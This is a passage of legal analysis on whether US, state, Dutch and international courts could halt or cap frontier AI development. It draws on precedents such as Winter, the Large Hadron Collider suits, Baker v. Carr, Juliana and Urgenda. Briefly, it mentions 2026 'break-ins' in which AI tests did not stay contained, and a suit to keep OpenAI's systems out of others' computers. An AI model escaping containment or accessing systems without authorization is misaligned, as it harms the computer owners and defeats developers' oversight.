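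The companies would certainly appeal, and in California the wording of the order can determine whether it applies during the appeal. In *Daly v. San Bernardino County Board of Supervisors* (2021), the state's Supreme Court explained that an appeal automatically suspends an order to do something, but normally not an order to refrain from something. A ban on starting new training runs would therefore apply at once, unless a higher court agreed to suspend it. An order to delete or retrain a finished model would have no effect until the appeal ended, possibly years later. In federal court, suspension is not automatic for either kind of order, so a defendant has to ask for it. The Navy obtained a suspension in *Winter* when the trial judge first banned its sonar training outright.

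### A worked example: no model "more capable" than today's

If a judge in San Francisco granted roughly what the four nonprofits want, the order would bar each defendant, until trial, from building a model more capable than the best one it had on 12 November 2026.

The judge first has to set the baseline. Companies keep unreleased and partly trained models, and only they know how capable these are. If the order counts only released models, it might forbid a company to keep improving a model it has already built. If it counts all models, the company has an incentive to overstate the capabilities of its unfinished ones. A separate baseline for each company would also keep the weakest of the five companies behind the strongest. A common ceiling set at the leader's level would be fairer, but it would let the other four keep building until they caught up.

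The order would also have to define "more capable". A new model may be better at chemistry and worse at writing code, so the order needs a list of tests and a rule for combining the scores. Counting any improvement on any test as a violation would forbid a lot of harmless work, including attempts to make a model more reliable. But if only the average counts, a company could build a model that is much better at hacking and mediocre at everything else. Models can also improve without further training, for example when engineers give them better tools or more computing time for each answer. The judge would have to decide whether a company that does this has "built" a more capable model.

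The biggest difficulty is timing. A company that was honestly surprised by what its finished model could do has a good defence to contempt, so a workable order would need a limit that the company can check in advance, most likely a cap on training compute. The order could also require tests at fixed intervals during training, and require the company to stop if scores pass a set level. The judge would have to lower the cap as training methods improved, and each change would bring the parties back to court.

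No judge could supervise this personally. Courts can appoint an outside expert, paid by the parties, who would need access to the companies' computing records and unreleased models. There is a precedent of sorts in the federal antitrust case against Microsoft. The final judgment of 2002 created a committee of three technical experts with access to the company's source code, and the court's supervision continued until 2011. Microsoft had agreed to most of those terms, however, and was not trying to conceal anything as easy to copy as a training run. (The drafters of AI treaties face the same problem of monitoring training from outside.)

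However well drafted, the order would not bind many developers. In the United States, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia all develop models and are not defendants. The order also would not cover a startup founded by researchers who had left one of the five defendants, unless they were helping their former employer evade it. Abroad, DeepSeek, Alibaba and France's Mistral could continue developing models. A defendant might license a better model from one of these companies, since the order forbids only building one.

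A court can order a company under its jurisdiction to do or stop doing something in other places, so OpenAI could not escape an order simply by moving a training run to another country. But California's courts presume that the state's statutes do not govern conduct outside the state. SpaceX, which has its headquarters in Texas and large data centers in Tennessee, would have a better argument that those statutes do not cover its conduct than companies whose executives and researchers work in California.

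### When the chance of catastrophe is small or unknown

In 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole or some other runaway process that would destroy the Earth. They sued the American agencies that had helped pay for the collider and CERN, the European organisation that runs it. Their claim relied on the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires a study of environmental effects before any "major Federal action".

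U.S. courts dismissed a lawsuit over CERN's Large Hadron Collider without deciding whether the collider was safe. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii found that the United States had paid $531 million of the $5.84 billion construction cost and had no vote in CERN's council. That was too little money and control to make the collider a major federal action, so the court had no jurisdiction. In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), the Ninth Circuit affirmed the dismissal for lack of standing. It held that a speculative fear of future harm is not an injury, and added that an order would be useless anyway because CERN controlled the collider and the plaintiffs had never properly served CERN with the lawsuit.

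Plaintiffs in AI cases have avoided that second mistake by suing the companies that train the models. Someone who tried to stop a Chinese developer through an American court would have Wagner's problem, because even a sympathetic judge could not bind the people in control.

In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the law professor Eric Johnson asked what a judge should do if such a case ever got past these preliminary questions. He expected similar cases to follow and named "artificially intelligent machines" among the possible causes. He showed that the usual methods give absurd results when the possible loss is the whole planet. One method compares the cost of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause. If the loss is infinite, the result is zero when the probability is zero, but infinite when the probability is one in a trillion. Physicists who say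 there is no significant risk could mean either probability.

Putting a finite price on human extinction doesn't help much, because small changes to the guesses can reverse the result. Johnson examined Judge Richard Posner's calculation for an earlier American collider. Posner put the present value of its scientific benefits at $2.1 billion and its costs at $1.7 billion. He assumed a one-in-10-million chance of extinction in each of ten years and a loss of $500 trillion, for an expected loss of $500 million. That made the project $100 million worse than doing nothing. When Johnson slightly changed the guesses for the yearly benefit and the value of a life, the same project gained $1.1 billion.

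Judges cannot easily rely on expert witnesses either. Federal courts ask whether an expert's theory is testable and whether other scientists accept it. In the black hole case, the only conclusive test was the experiment itself, and the scientists whose acceptance mattered depended on colliders for their careers. AI cases pose a similar problem because many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the defendants or own shares in them.

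Johnson therefore proposed that judges examine the people who give the assurances. A court can ask whether the underlying theory is new and changing quickly, how often work of that kind contains errors, whether the organisation discourages dissent, and who gains if the project goes ahead. He borrowed part of the reasoning from Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, philosophers at Oxford, who wrote the overall probability of a disaster as

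P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(argument sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(argument flawed).

Suppose an expert calculates a risk of one in a billion, but the calculation has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds about one in a million to the risk, a thousand times the expert's figure. The judge therefore learns far more by asking how reliable the expert is than by checking the physics. In the collider's case, physicists had replaced their main safety argument about black holes twice in under ten years.

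This approach suits AI fairly well. Judges are used to reading internal emails and incident reports, and the break-ins of 2026 are evidence of the kind of error Johnson had in mind, since the companies had expected their tests to stay contained. But the approach only helps a judge decide how far to trust an assurance. The judge would still need to know the chance of disaster if the assurance is wrong, which matters as much in the formula above as the chance of error, and nobody knows it for a frontier model. Expert fallibility can't be enough to stop a project, because all experts are fallible and a judge would have to stop every project. Johnson took no position on whether a court should halt the collider.

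### The bacteria that a court did stop

In 1984, a federal court halted an experiment with a new technology without deciding how dangerous the technology was. Scientists at Berkeley wanted to spray crops with genetically altered bacteria to protect the plants from frost. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had approved the experiment, which would have been the first deliberate release of engineered organisms into the open environment. Three environmental groups and two individuals sued under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), and the judge stopped the experiment a week before it was due to begin.

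The D.C. Circuit's *Foundation on Economic Trends, et al. v. Margaret M. Heckler* (1985) upheld that part of the order. The judges quoted a congressional report that described such releases as a "low probability, high consequence risk", but did not estimate either the probability or the consequences. The NIH had a legal duty to consider what would happen if the bacteria spread, but its record dealt with the question in a single sentence, taken almost word for word from the scientists' proposal. That failure was enough to make the approval unlawful. The university objected that NEPA applies only to federal agencies, but the court could stop it too because it needed a valid federal approval to go ahead.

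The trial judge had also forbidden the NIH to approve any other release. The D.C. Circuit struck out this ban as too broad, but warned that another careless approval would also be halted. The halt itself was temporary. In November 1985 the federal environmental regulator, the EPA (1985), gave a California company permits to test two similar strains, and a court upheld that decision in March 1986, according to ELR's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986). The first approved field test took place in 1987.

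*Heckler* is the best precedent for people who want a court to act under uncertainty, but AI plaintiffs can't yet make much use of it. Nobody needs federal approval to train a model, so they have no careless approval to challenge. Later rulings have also weakened the precedent. In *Winter*, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to restrict the Navy's training just because an environmental study might be missing. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), it told judges to defer substantially to agencies about what such a study must contain. But if Congress required a licence for large training runs, a court could stop an unlicensed run, or one that an agency had approved without proper review, and would not need to predict what the model would do.

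### Can a judge pick the number?

Without a licensing law, a judge who wants to limit a company has to choose the limit. In the best-known attempt, the environmental group Milieudefensie argued that Shell's contribution to climate change breached the general duty of care in Dutch law. In May 2021 the District Court of The Hague agreed and ordered Shell to cut its net carbon dioxide emissions 45% from 2019 levels by 2030. The target covered the whole group and included emissions from customers burning Shell's fuel, although for those Shell only had to make its best efforts.

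The Hague Court of Appeal reversed the order in November 2024. It accepted that Shell has a legal duty to limit its emissions but found no basis for a particular percentage. The 45% came from studies of what the whole world must do, and scientists did not agree on what share should fall to one oil company. The court also doubted that the order would work, because Shell could comply by no longer reselling other producers' fuel, which competitors would then sell instead. Milieudefensie took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court in February 2025. In May 2025 it announced a second case to stop Shell from investing in new oil and gas fields. A court could order that kind of ban without having to choose a percentage.

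A judge setting a ceiling for AI training would have even less evidence to base it on. Climate scientists can relate total emissions to a rise in temperature, but nobody can say how many computing operations it takes to produce a dangerous model. The objection about competitors is also at least as strong as it was for Shell. An appeals court might well agree that AI developers owe the public a duty of care and still strike down the trial judge's ceiling.

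### What a settlement could add

The parties can avoid some of these problems by agreeing on the limits themselves. In the 1990s, American states sued the cigarette companies, mainly to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. In November 1998, 46 states settled with the four largest manufacturers. The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to give up billboards, cartoon characters and most other marketing that appealed to children. They closed their joint research and lobbying bodies and opened millions of internal documents to the public. Courts in each state entered the terms as orders, so a company that broke them could be held in contempt.

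The settlement bound only the companies that agreed to it, so the states passed laws requiring other manufacturers to put money aside for future claims. These laws kept newcomers from undercutting the participating companies simply by staying out. Dozens of smaller manufacturers later joined the settlement, partly because of these laws.

In a settlement, AI developers could agree to terms that no judge would impose after a trial. They might accept a compute ceiling that outside experts revise every year, independent tests before each larger run, or a pause in using AI to direct AI research. Their own engineers could help write the definitions, which would remove much of the difficulty with the phrase "more capable". Each company would also know that the other signatories were under the same restrictions.

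The states are better placed than the nonprofits to get such an agreement. The cigarette companies paid to end enormous claims for money. Private plaintiffs cannot win damages under California's Unfair Competition Law, but states can seek penalties and can promise to drop their own claims. But they could not give up the claims of injured individuals or stop Congress from overriding the terms later.

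A settlement would also need protection from antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. Cigarette companies faced antitrust suits over the 1998 agreement and largely defeated them, in part because state governments had negotiated it and passed laws to support it. A private deal with four nonprofits would have much weaker protection, and one lawsuit already accuses AI developers of illegally agreeing to slow down. The tobacco settlement also did not limit how many cigarettes a company could make or what it could put in them. Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration control over the product until 2009.

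## The political-question doctrine and other reasons for judges to stand aside

A federal judge can refuse to decide a case even when the plaintiff has standing and names a law that the defendant is breaking. Under the political-question doctrine, federal courts do not decide matters that the Constitution leaves to Congress or the President, or for which no judicial standard exists. OpenAI invoked the doctrine in *Hunt*, and any developer facing a similar suit in federal court will probably do the same. The doctrine does not bind state courts, where most of the current suits are, but state judges have other grounds for standing aside.

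### From *Marbury* to *Rucho*

The doctrine dates from *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), the case that also established the Supreme Court's power to strike down statutes. William Marbury sued because the new administration refused to deliver his commission as a justice of the peace, which the outgoing president had signed. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that "questions, in their nature political" could never come before the Court. On his account, a question is political when the law leaves an official free to choose. If the President picks a bad ambassador, for example, only Congress and the voters can hold him to account. But if a statute gives an official a specific duty and somebody's rights depend on it, a court can enforce that duty.

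The modern test comes from *Baker v. Carr* (1962). Tennessee had not redrawn its legislative districts since 1901, so some rural votes counted for many times as much as votes in the cities. The Supreme Court ruled that federal judges could hear the city voters' complaint. Justice William Brennan went through the earlier cases and found six signs of a political question:

- The text of the Constitution commits the issue to Congress or the President.
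- Judges have no manageable standard for resolving it.
- A court could not decide it without first making a policy choice of a kind that is not for judges.
- A court could not decide it without showing a lack of respect for another branch.
- There is an unusual need to stick to a political decision already made.
- Conflicting statements by different branches could cause embarrassment.

One sign of a political question can be enough for dismissal, but a court should dismiss a case only if it cannot decide the case without confronting that problem. Notice & Comment's *Eliminating State Law “Obstruction” of National Artificial Intelligence Policy* points out that Brennan gave most weight to whether the political branches should have the last word and whether judges have satisfactory criteria to apply. He also distinguished political questions from political cases, so a politically controversial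 lawsuit can still be decided under ordinary law.

Lower courts kept using the doctrine fairly freely in disputes touching on foreign policy until *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012). Congress had passed a law allowing Americans born in Jerusalem to have "Israel" recorded as their birthplace in their passports. The State Department refused to do so for Menachem Zivotofsky, and the lower courts dismissed his case because the status of Jerusalem was a matter for the President. Chief Justice John Roberts replied that the courts only had to decide whether the statute was constitutional, which is normal work for judges, and had not been asked to settle the status of Jerusalem. He called the doctrine a "narrow exception" and described it using only two of Brennan's signs, the constitutional commitment to another branch and the lack of a standard. Zivotofsky still lost in 2015, when the Court held that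 the statute intruded on the President's power to recognise foreign governments.

The Supreme Court still applies the exception. In *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), voters in North Carolina and Maryland complained that the party in power in their state had drawn congressional districts to favor itself. The Court held, by five votes to four, that federal courts cannot decide any such claims. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, accepted that the results could reasonably seem unjust. But some partisanship in drawing districts is lawful, and he found no standard in the Constitution for judging how much is too much.

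Standing and the political-question doctrine can both end a case before a judge considers the merits. If one plaintiff lacks standing, another whose injury qualifies can bring the same claim, but a federal court cannot decide a political question no matter who sues. Even Hugging Face, with its obvious injury, could not sue OpenAI in federal court if the issue were political. A new statute can sometimes remove this obstacle. If Congress passed the Sanders and Casar bill, a judge asked to stop a company from building superintelligence would only have to interpret and apply the statute, much as in *Zivotofsky*.

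### OpenAI's argument in *Hunt*

OpenAI first responded to Tamlyn Hunt's suit by arguing that regulating AI is a political question for Congress and the President, according to Hunt's account in Scientific American. The company developed this argument in an August 2025 filing, saying that courts cannot decide "general policy grievances that rest on policy choices and value determinations", according to MLex's *OpenAI defends motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025).

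Hunt answered that Congress had left the matter to the states. The Senate had just removed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill, and he argued that this left OpenAI's defence without a factual basis (MLex, *Attorney alleging OpenAI abandoned safety efforts says US states can regulate AI*, 2025). OpenAI said the argument lacked merit.

Neither side's argument is especially strong. The phrase "policy choices and value determinations" comes from *Japan Whaling Association v. American Cetacean Society* (1986), where the Supreme Court applied it to choices that the Constitution commits to Congress or the executive. The Court still decided the case, although it concerned a whaling agreement with Japan. OpenAI therefore needed to show that the Constitution reserves AI safety for the political branches, not just that the subject involves difficult values. Hunt was relying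 on a bill that Congress had not passed in the form its sponsors wanted, and a failed proposal does not give anyone powers. His point does have some force, though, because if Hawaii's legislature may regulate chatbots, it is hard to maintain that the Constitution leaves the whole subject to the federal government.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii found that Hunt lacked standing and said in a footnote that it "declines to wade into" the political-question doctrine, partly because an amended complaint might make the argument irrelevant. Hunt then amended his complaint and asked again for an order against the use of AI in Hawaii. On 9 October 2025 the judge told OpenAI to respond, according to Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025). No court appears to have ruled yet on whether a suit to restrain AI development raises a political question.

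### A federal nuisance suit against the companies

Suppose a plaintiff with standing asked a federal judge to freeze frontier AI development as a public nuisance. The Constitution does not obviously commit that issue to another branch. Congress's power to regulate AI as interstate commerce does not by itself keep courts out, because Congress has the same power over cars and medicines, and people injured by those products routinely sue the manufacturers.

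A company can still benefit from the doctrine if the suit really challenges a government decision. *Corrie v. Caterpillar* (2007) is the leading example in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California and Hawaii, and the judge in *Hunt* cited it. An Israeli army bulldozer killed Rachel Corrie, an American activist, in Gaza in 2003. Her parents and several Palestinian families sued Caterpillar, the manufacturer, and one of their claims was public nuisance. The US government had paid for the bulldozers as military aid to Israel. The court dismissed the case because it could not find Caterpillar liable without questioning the decision to give that aid.

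OpenAI and Anthropic train their models mostly with private money and for commercial reasons, so a court could rule against them without condemning a decision by the President. The administration's general enthusiasm for AI is much less specific than the government's payment for particular bulldozers in *Corrie*. A model built for the Pentagon at its request would be closer to that case.

The lack of a standard is a more serious difficulty, and judges disagreed about it in the early climate cases. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut*, eight states, New York City and three land trusts sued five large electricity producers, asking for a cap on each producer's carbon dioxide emissions that would fall every year for at least a decade. A federal judge in New York dismissed the case in 2005 because setting the cap meant balancing environmental, economic and diplomatic interests. Judges in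 California used similar reasoning to dismiss that state's nuisance suit against six carmakers in 2007 and, in 2009, a suit by Kivalina, an Alaskan village that had to move because of coastal erosion.

The appeals court in New York disagreed. It held that judges have long decided whether pollution is unreasonable and that ruling on five defendants did not require a national climate policy. The case reached the Supreme Court in 2011, but the justices split four to four on the preliminary objections, which left the appeals court's view standing without making it a national precedent. The Ninth Circuit then decided *Kivalina* on other grounds in 2012. It is therefore still unsettled in California's federal courts whether nuisance law gives judges a sufficient standard for a risk of this size.

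*Rucho* probably makes the plaintiffs' position worse. Some risk from new technology is lawful, just as some partisanship in drawing districts is, and a judge would have to say how much is too much. The four nonprofits in San Francisco would avoid choosing a number by freezing capabilities at the level of 12 November 2026, a date they chose because they filed their suit then. A court would still need a reason to treat models at that level as acceptable and slightly better ones as intolerable. Deciding that the country should forgo the benefits of better models also comes close to the kind of policy choice that Brennan said was not for judges. LASST, which only wants to keep OpenAI's systems out of other people's computers, would have none of these problems, because the legislature has already said that unauthorised access is wrong.

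Brennan's last three signs, which concern friction with the other branches, carry less weight after *Zivotofsky*. Congress has also made no decision about a freeze that a judge could contradict. The administration could argue that it is discussing AI with China and that an order stopping American companies would give away something it might want to trade. A judge would probably take that argument seriously when choosing a remedy. But it is a weak reason to refuse to hear the case, since Brennan wrote that courts can decide many cases that touch on foreign relations.

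### A suit to make the government act

Someone who wants a limit on every American developer might sue the federal government and ask a court to order it to regulate AI or negotiate a treaty. Such an order would reach much further than one against five companies, but the plaintiff would have a far weaker case.

In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States tested 67 nuclear weapons between 1946 and 1958, sued the United States in a federal court in California. It alleged that the United States had breached Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which each party undertakes to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament. It asked the court to order the United States to convene such negotiations within a year.

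In *Republic of the Marshall Islands v. United States* (2017), the Ninth Circuit held that Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is not self-executing, meaning that American courts cannot apply it without a further statute. The court therefore could not provide the remedy the Marshall Islands needed for standing. It also held that the claim raised a political question. The Constitution gives the President the power to make treaties, with the Senate's consent, and the court had no standard for deciding which measures would be "effective" or whether the President had pursued them early enough. The judges wrote that an order to negotiate in good faith would make the judiciary a "nanny to the executive".

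A plaintiff seeking limits on frontier AI would have a weaker starting point than the Marshall Islands did, because no treaty in force requires the United States to negotiate such limits. The plaintiff would need to find that duty in the Constitution. A judge who found such a duty would have to supervise talks that also depend on China, and the President could undermine them by refusing every proposal. Almost all of Brennan's signs of a political question are present. Diplomacy belongs to the President, no standard exists for judging good-faith bargaining over AI, and a court that demanded a treaty while the White House opposed one would give foreign governments a conflicting account of American policy.

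A suit to force domestic regulation would avoid the diplomacy, but a court could still refuse to order a regulatory plan, as happened in *Juliana v. United States*. Twenty-one young people sued in Oregon in 2015, claiming a constitutional right to a climate capable of sustaining human life, and asked the court to order a federal plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions. In 2020 the Ninth Circuit accepted much of their evidence and agreed that some of them had suffered concrete injuries, but dismissed the case two to one, holding that no federal court has the power to design and supervise such a plan. The ruling was formally about standing, but the majority relied on *Rucho* and said it had no standard for judging whether a plan was good enough. The dissenting judge thought that courts should not stand by while the government brought about the country's destruction. The Supreme Court declined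 to take the case in March 2025.

The plaintiffs in *Juliana* could at least point to decades in which the government subsidised fossil fuels and leased public land for drilling. The complaint about AI is mostly that the government has done nothing, and the Supreme Court has generally read the Constitution as limiting what officials do to people and as giving officials few duties to protect them from private companies.

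Courts do order the government to act when a statute requires a specific action. If Congress required the Commerce Department to issue rules on large training runs by a certain date and the department missed the deadline, a judge could order it to issue the rules. This is Marshall's distinction between choices and duties. So far Congress has not created such a duty for frontier AI.

### State courts and federal law

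The political-question doctrine keeps federal judges from deciding questions that belong to Congress or the President. It rests on the division of powers within the federal government, and a state can divide its own powers differently. Roberts said in *Rucho* that state courts could still apply their own constitutions and statutes to partisan gerrymandering, and several have done so. A state judge in San Francisco therefore does not need to apply the *Baker v. Carr* test before hearing a claim under California law.

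States can adopt similar rules. Alaska's Supreme Court applied the factors Justice Brennan listed in *Baker v. Carr* when it refused, in *Kanuk v. State* (2014), to tell the state government how far to reduce emissions. But the plaintiffs in that case also wanted a policy from a government, while those now before California's courts seek orders against companies under statutes and nuisance law.

The larger threat to those suits is federal law, which can displace judge-made rules and preempt state ones. In *American Electric Power*, the Supreme Court held, without dissent on this point, that the Clean Air Act had displaced any right to sue over emissions under federal nuisance law. It was enough that Congress had put the EPA in charge of the subject, even if the agency had set no limits. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg also observed that judges cannot commission studies or consult the public as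 an agency can. The Ninth Circuit applied the same rule in *Kivalina*, even though the village wanted money rather than a cap on emissions.

Frontier AI has no equivalent of the Clean Air Act, so nothing has displaced or preempted a nuisance claim against a developer in this way. A federal AI statute might, depending on its wording. The current text of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would preserve generally applicable law. Public nuisance and the UCL are generally applicable, so the nonprofits' suit might well survive. The companies could reply that a court-ordered freeze is a new obligation even if it rests on existing law, and that it conflicts with Congress's choice to let the Secretary of Commerce decide when to halt development.

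### The Boulder climate case

The U.S. Supreme Court is now considering how far state law can reach when the harm is global. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and Suncor in 2018 for damages over climate change. They claim public and private nuisance, among other things, and allege that the companies misled the public about fossil fuels. The Colorado Supreme Court voted five to two in May 2025 to let the case proceed. In *Suncor Energy, Inc. v. Commissioners of Boulder County* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed to decide whether federal law precludes such claims, and it told the parties to also argue whether it has jurisdiction at this stage.

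The Supreme Court heard Boulder's case on 5 October 2026. Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Justices Skeptical of Big Oil Bid* (2026) quotes the companies' lawyer, Kannon Shanmugam, complaining of a trend toward resolving political issues in court rather than "in the political branches where they belong". His complaint is close to OpenAI's argument in *Hunt*, but here it supports a preemption claim, since the political-question doctrine would not stop a Colorado court. The Trump administration supported the companies. CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit* reports that Justice Brett Kavanaugh seemed receptive to their argument and said repeatedly that four of the Court's decisions since 1972 had made interstate pollution a matter of federal law. Chief Justice Roberts pointed out that state courts often hear cases about conduct elsewhere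 that has broad effects. Justice Elena Kagan compared the suit to those against tobacco and opioid companies.

The case was still undecided on 20 November, when *How 3 Pending Cases May Reshape State GHG Liability Rules* (Andrée, Christensen and Paul, 2026) called the decision forthcoming. A ruling is likely in spring 2027. Justice Samuel Alito has withdrawn from the case, so the Court could split four to four, which would leave the Colorado ruling in place. The Court could also send the case back without deciding the main issue.

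The Court's reasoning matters more to AI plaintiffs than who wins. If Boulder loses its climate suit because of the Clean Air Act, companies that train AI models gain little, since no comparable statute protects them. But the oil companies and the federal government also argue more broadly that the Constitution itself prevents one state from applying its law to a national or worldwide problem. If the Court accepts that, AI developers will make the same argument about the risk of a global catastrophe.

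Even then, the suits in California would be safer than Florida's. National Law Review's *Suncor v. Boulder County* explains that much of the argument in October was about the difference between the state where pollution originates and the state where it does harm. The companies say that the Court's precedents let only the state where pollution originates apply its own law to the polluter. Colorado is a state where harm occurs, and so is Florida in its case against OpenAI, which does not build its models there. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters in California, so a California judge would be applying local law to decisions that executives made in the state. This argument is weaker in suits against SpaceX, which is based in Texas.

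The administration's position in Boulder's case also suggests that it might claim AI is a federal matter and then decline to regulate it. In 2026 the EPA withdrew its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. Aspen Public Radio noted in *SCOTUS hears arguments on whether Colorado or federal court should hear Boulder* (2026) that the federal government had in effect given up its ability to regulate these emissions while arguing that only it may do so.

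### Foreign affairs and the government's own lawsuits

Preemption can also come from the federal government's power over foreign relations. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that required insurers to disclose policies sold in Europe before and during the Holocaust. Presidents had negotiated agreements with Germany and other countries to settle such claims through a voluntary fund, and five of the nine justices thought California's law interfered with that effort. An appeals court in New York used related reasoning against New York City's climate suit, which it said risked "jeopardizing our nation's foreign policy goals" (Colorado Politics, 2025).

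It is uncertain how much force this doctrine still has. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Cert Grant in Climate Case* (2026) calls it "controversial and mostly moribund". The AI companies would have trouble using it today, because the United States and China have agreed to talk but have no agreement that a state injunction could disrupt. Their argument would be much stronger if the two governments agreed on rules that allowed training to continue under certain conditions. A treaty meant to restrain frontier AI could then help the companies defeat a stricter order from a state court.

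The Justice Department can also intervene directly. In August 2026 it filed a statement supporting xAI's federal suit against a Minnesota law on AI tools that produce fake nude images, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). In November it announced a Super Intelligence Task Force. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, it takes over the work of the AI task force created in January and coordinates the department's civil suits over AI.

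Stopping a lawsuit in a state court is harder than challenging a statute. In 2025 the federal government sued Hawaii over the state's climate litigation against oil companies, and a federal judge dismissed the suit on 15 April 2026 (*USA vs. State of Hawaii Climate Change Lawsuit Order to Dismiss*, 2026). The department would probably do better to support the defendants in San Francisco with a statement of its own.

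The political-question doctrine might even work against the administration. Federal courts sometimes strike down state laws that burden interstate commerce too heavily, even when no federal statute conflicts with them. Bernard Bell, the law professor who wrote the Notice & Comment article, proposes that judges dismiss challenges on this ground as political questions when the Justice Department brings them against state AI laws that treat local and outside companies alike. He argues that the Constitution gives Congress the power over interstate commerce, that judges have no manageable standard for AI policy, and that a President who wants state laws gone should ask Congress. Bell concedes that it is odd to apply the doctrine to one kind of plaintiff when it normally bars all of them. His proposal would also leave companies free to bring the same challenge themselves, as xAI did in Colorado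 and Minnesota.

### Why a California judge might abstain

Even if federal law doesn't block the nonprofits' suit, the judge can refuse the order they want, because injunctions under the UCL are equitable remedies, which judges may withhold. California's appeals courts have told trial judges to abstain when a claim would draw them into complex economic policy, when an order would be too burdensome to supervise, or when the plaintiff has a better remedy elsewhere.

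*Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007) is a typical case of judicial abstention. A patient's representative sued a group of nursing homes under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) for employing too few nurses. The standard was clear enough, since the legislature had set a minimum number of nursing hours per patient, but the court abstained because checking the hours at many homes over several years was work for the state's health department.

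By that reasoning, a freeze on frontier AI looks like an obvious candidate for abstention, because a judge would have to supervise it for years with no numerical limit from the legislature to start from. The nonprofits' best reply is that no other body is doing this job. The court in *Alvarado* could leave the problem to a regulator with inspectors, but SB 53 gives no agency the power to approve or stop a training run.

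If there were an AI regulator, a court might have to wait for it to act. In *Farmers Insurance Exchange v. Superior Court* (1992), California's attorney general sued insurers under the UCL for withholding a discount from good drivers. The California Supreme Court told the trial court to pause the case until the Insurance Commissioner had considered the matter. Public prosecutors, despite their advantages over nonprofits, can't avoid this kind of delay. A new AI regulator could therefore delay the lawsuits that people bring because there is no regulator, at least until it had made its own decision.

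Abstention has limits too. In *Arce v. Kaiser Foundation Health Plan* (2010), a California appeals court declined to abstain from deciding whether a health insurer's refusal to pay for certain autism treatments broke the law. Interpreting a statute is a judge's job, even when the industry involved is complicated. LASST can make the same argument, since the court would only have to decide whether OpenAI broke the hacking statute and order it not to do so again. A judge could also hear the coalition's whole case, find that some of the companies' practices are unlawful, and abstain only from ordering the freeze.

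### The Dutch court that set a number

Dutch courts have done roughly what the Ninth Circuit refused to do in *Juliana*. The environmental foundation Urgenda and about 900 citizens sued the Dutch state in 2013. In 2015 the District Court of The Hague ordered the state to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the order in December 2019.

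The Dutch Supreme Court based the duty on the European Convention on Human Rights, which Dutch judges can apply directly. Articles 2 and 8 protect life and private life, and they require a state to take suitable measures against a real and immediate risk to people's lives, even if the danger will take decades to materialise. The state's share of the blame for climate change was small, but the court held that each country must do its part and can't use other countries' share as an excuse.

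The government objected that emissions targets are a matter for politics. The court agreed that the government and parliament have wide discretion over climate policy, but said judges must still decide whether those bodies have stayed within the law, and that protecting people's rights against the state is part of a court's task in a democracy. The International Court of Justice has likewise held that a question does not stop being legal because it has political aspects. The Dutch court's order also left the government to choose the measures, such as closing power stations or taxing fuel. Dutch emissions in 2020 were about 25% below the 1990 level, partly because of the pandemic and a mild winter.

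The number came from outside the court. The UN's climate panel had concluded that developed countries needed to cut emissions by 25% to 40% by 2020 to keep warming within an agreed limit. Governments had repeatedly endorsed that range at climate conferences, and the Netherlands had planned a 30% cut before lowering its target. The judges took the bottom of the range as the minimum the state owed its citizens. The court that reversed the order against Shell found no similar consensus on how much a single company should cut.

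A European plaintiff could try the same argument over AI, and the Convention also binds the United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. The plaintiff would need evidence that the risk to life is real and that scientists and governments agree on some minimum response. Neither kind of evidence exists yet in the form that persuaded the Dutch judges. The compute thresholds in EU and California law determine which developers have to document their work, and no government has accepted them as the point where training becomes too dangerous. A court could more easily order a government to study the risk or to adopt a policy of the government's choosing.

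A victory in the Netherlands would not bind OpenAI or DeepSeek. It could still have effects abroad, because the Dutch state licenses exports by ASML, the only manufacturer of the machines used to make the most advanced AI chips. But a duty to protect people in the Netherlands would not easily justify an order restricting those exports, and Dutch judges normally give the government the most freedom in foreign policy.

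## The International Court of Justice in disputes between states, and the Security Council

A government worried about AI development in another country can do little through its own courts, but it could sue that country at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court. Such a lawsuit, called a contentious case, ends in a judgment that binds both states. Only states can be parties, so Germany could in principle sue the United States but not OpenAI.

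### Who has agreed to be sued

The ICJ can decide a case only if both states have consented, and UN membership does not count as consent. Two governments can agree to submit a particular dispute, or they may both belong to a treaty with a clause that sends disputes about the treaty to the Court. A state can also accept jurisdiction after being sued, an option listed in a handbook by the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, though few states take it.

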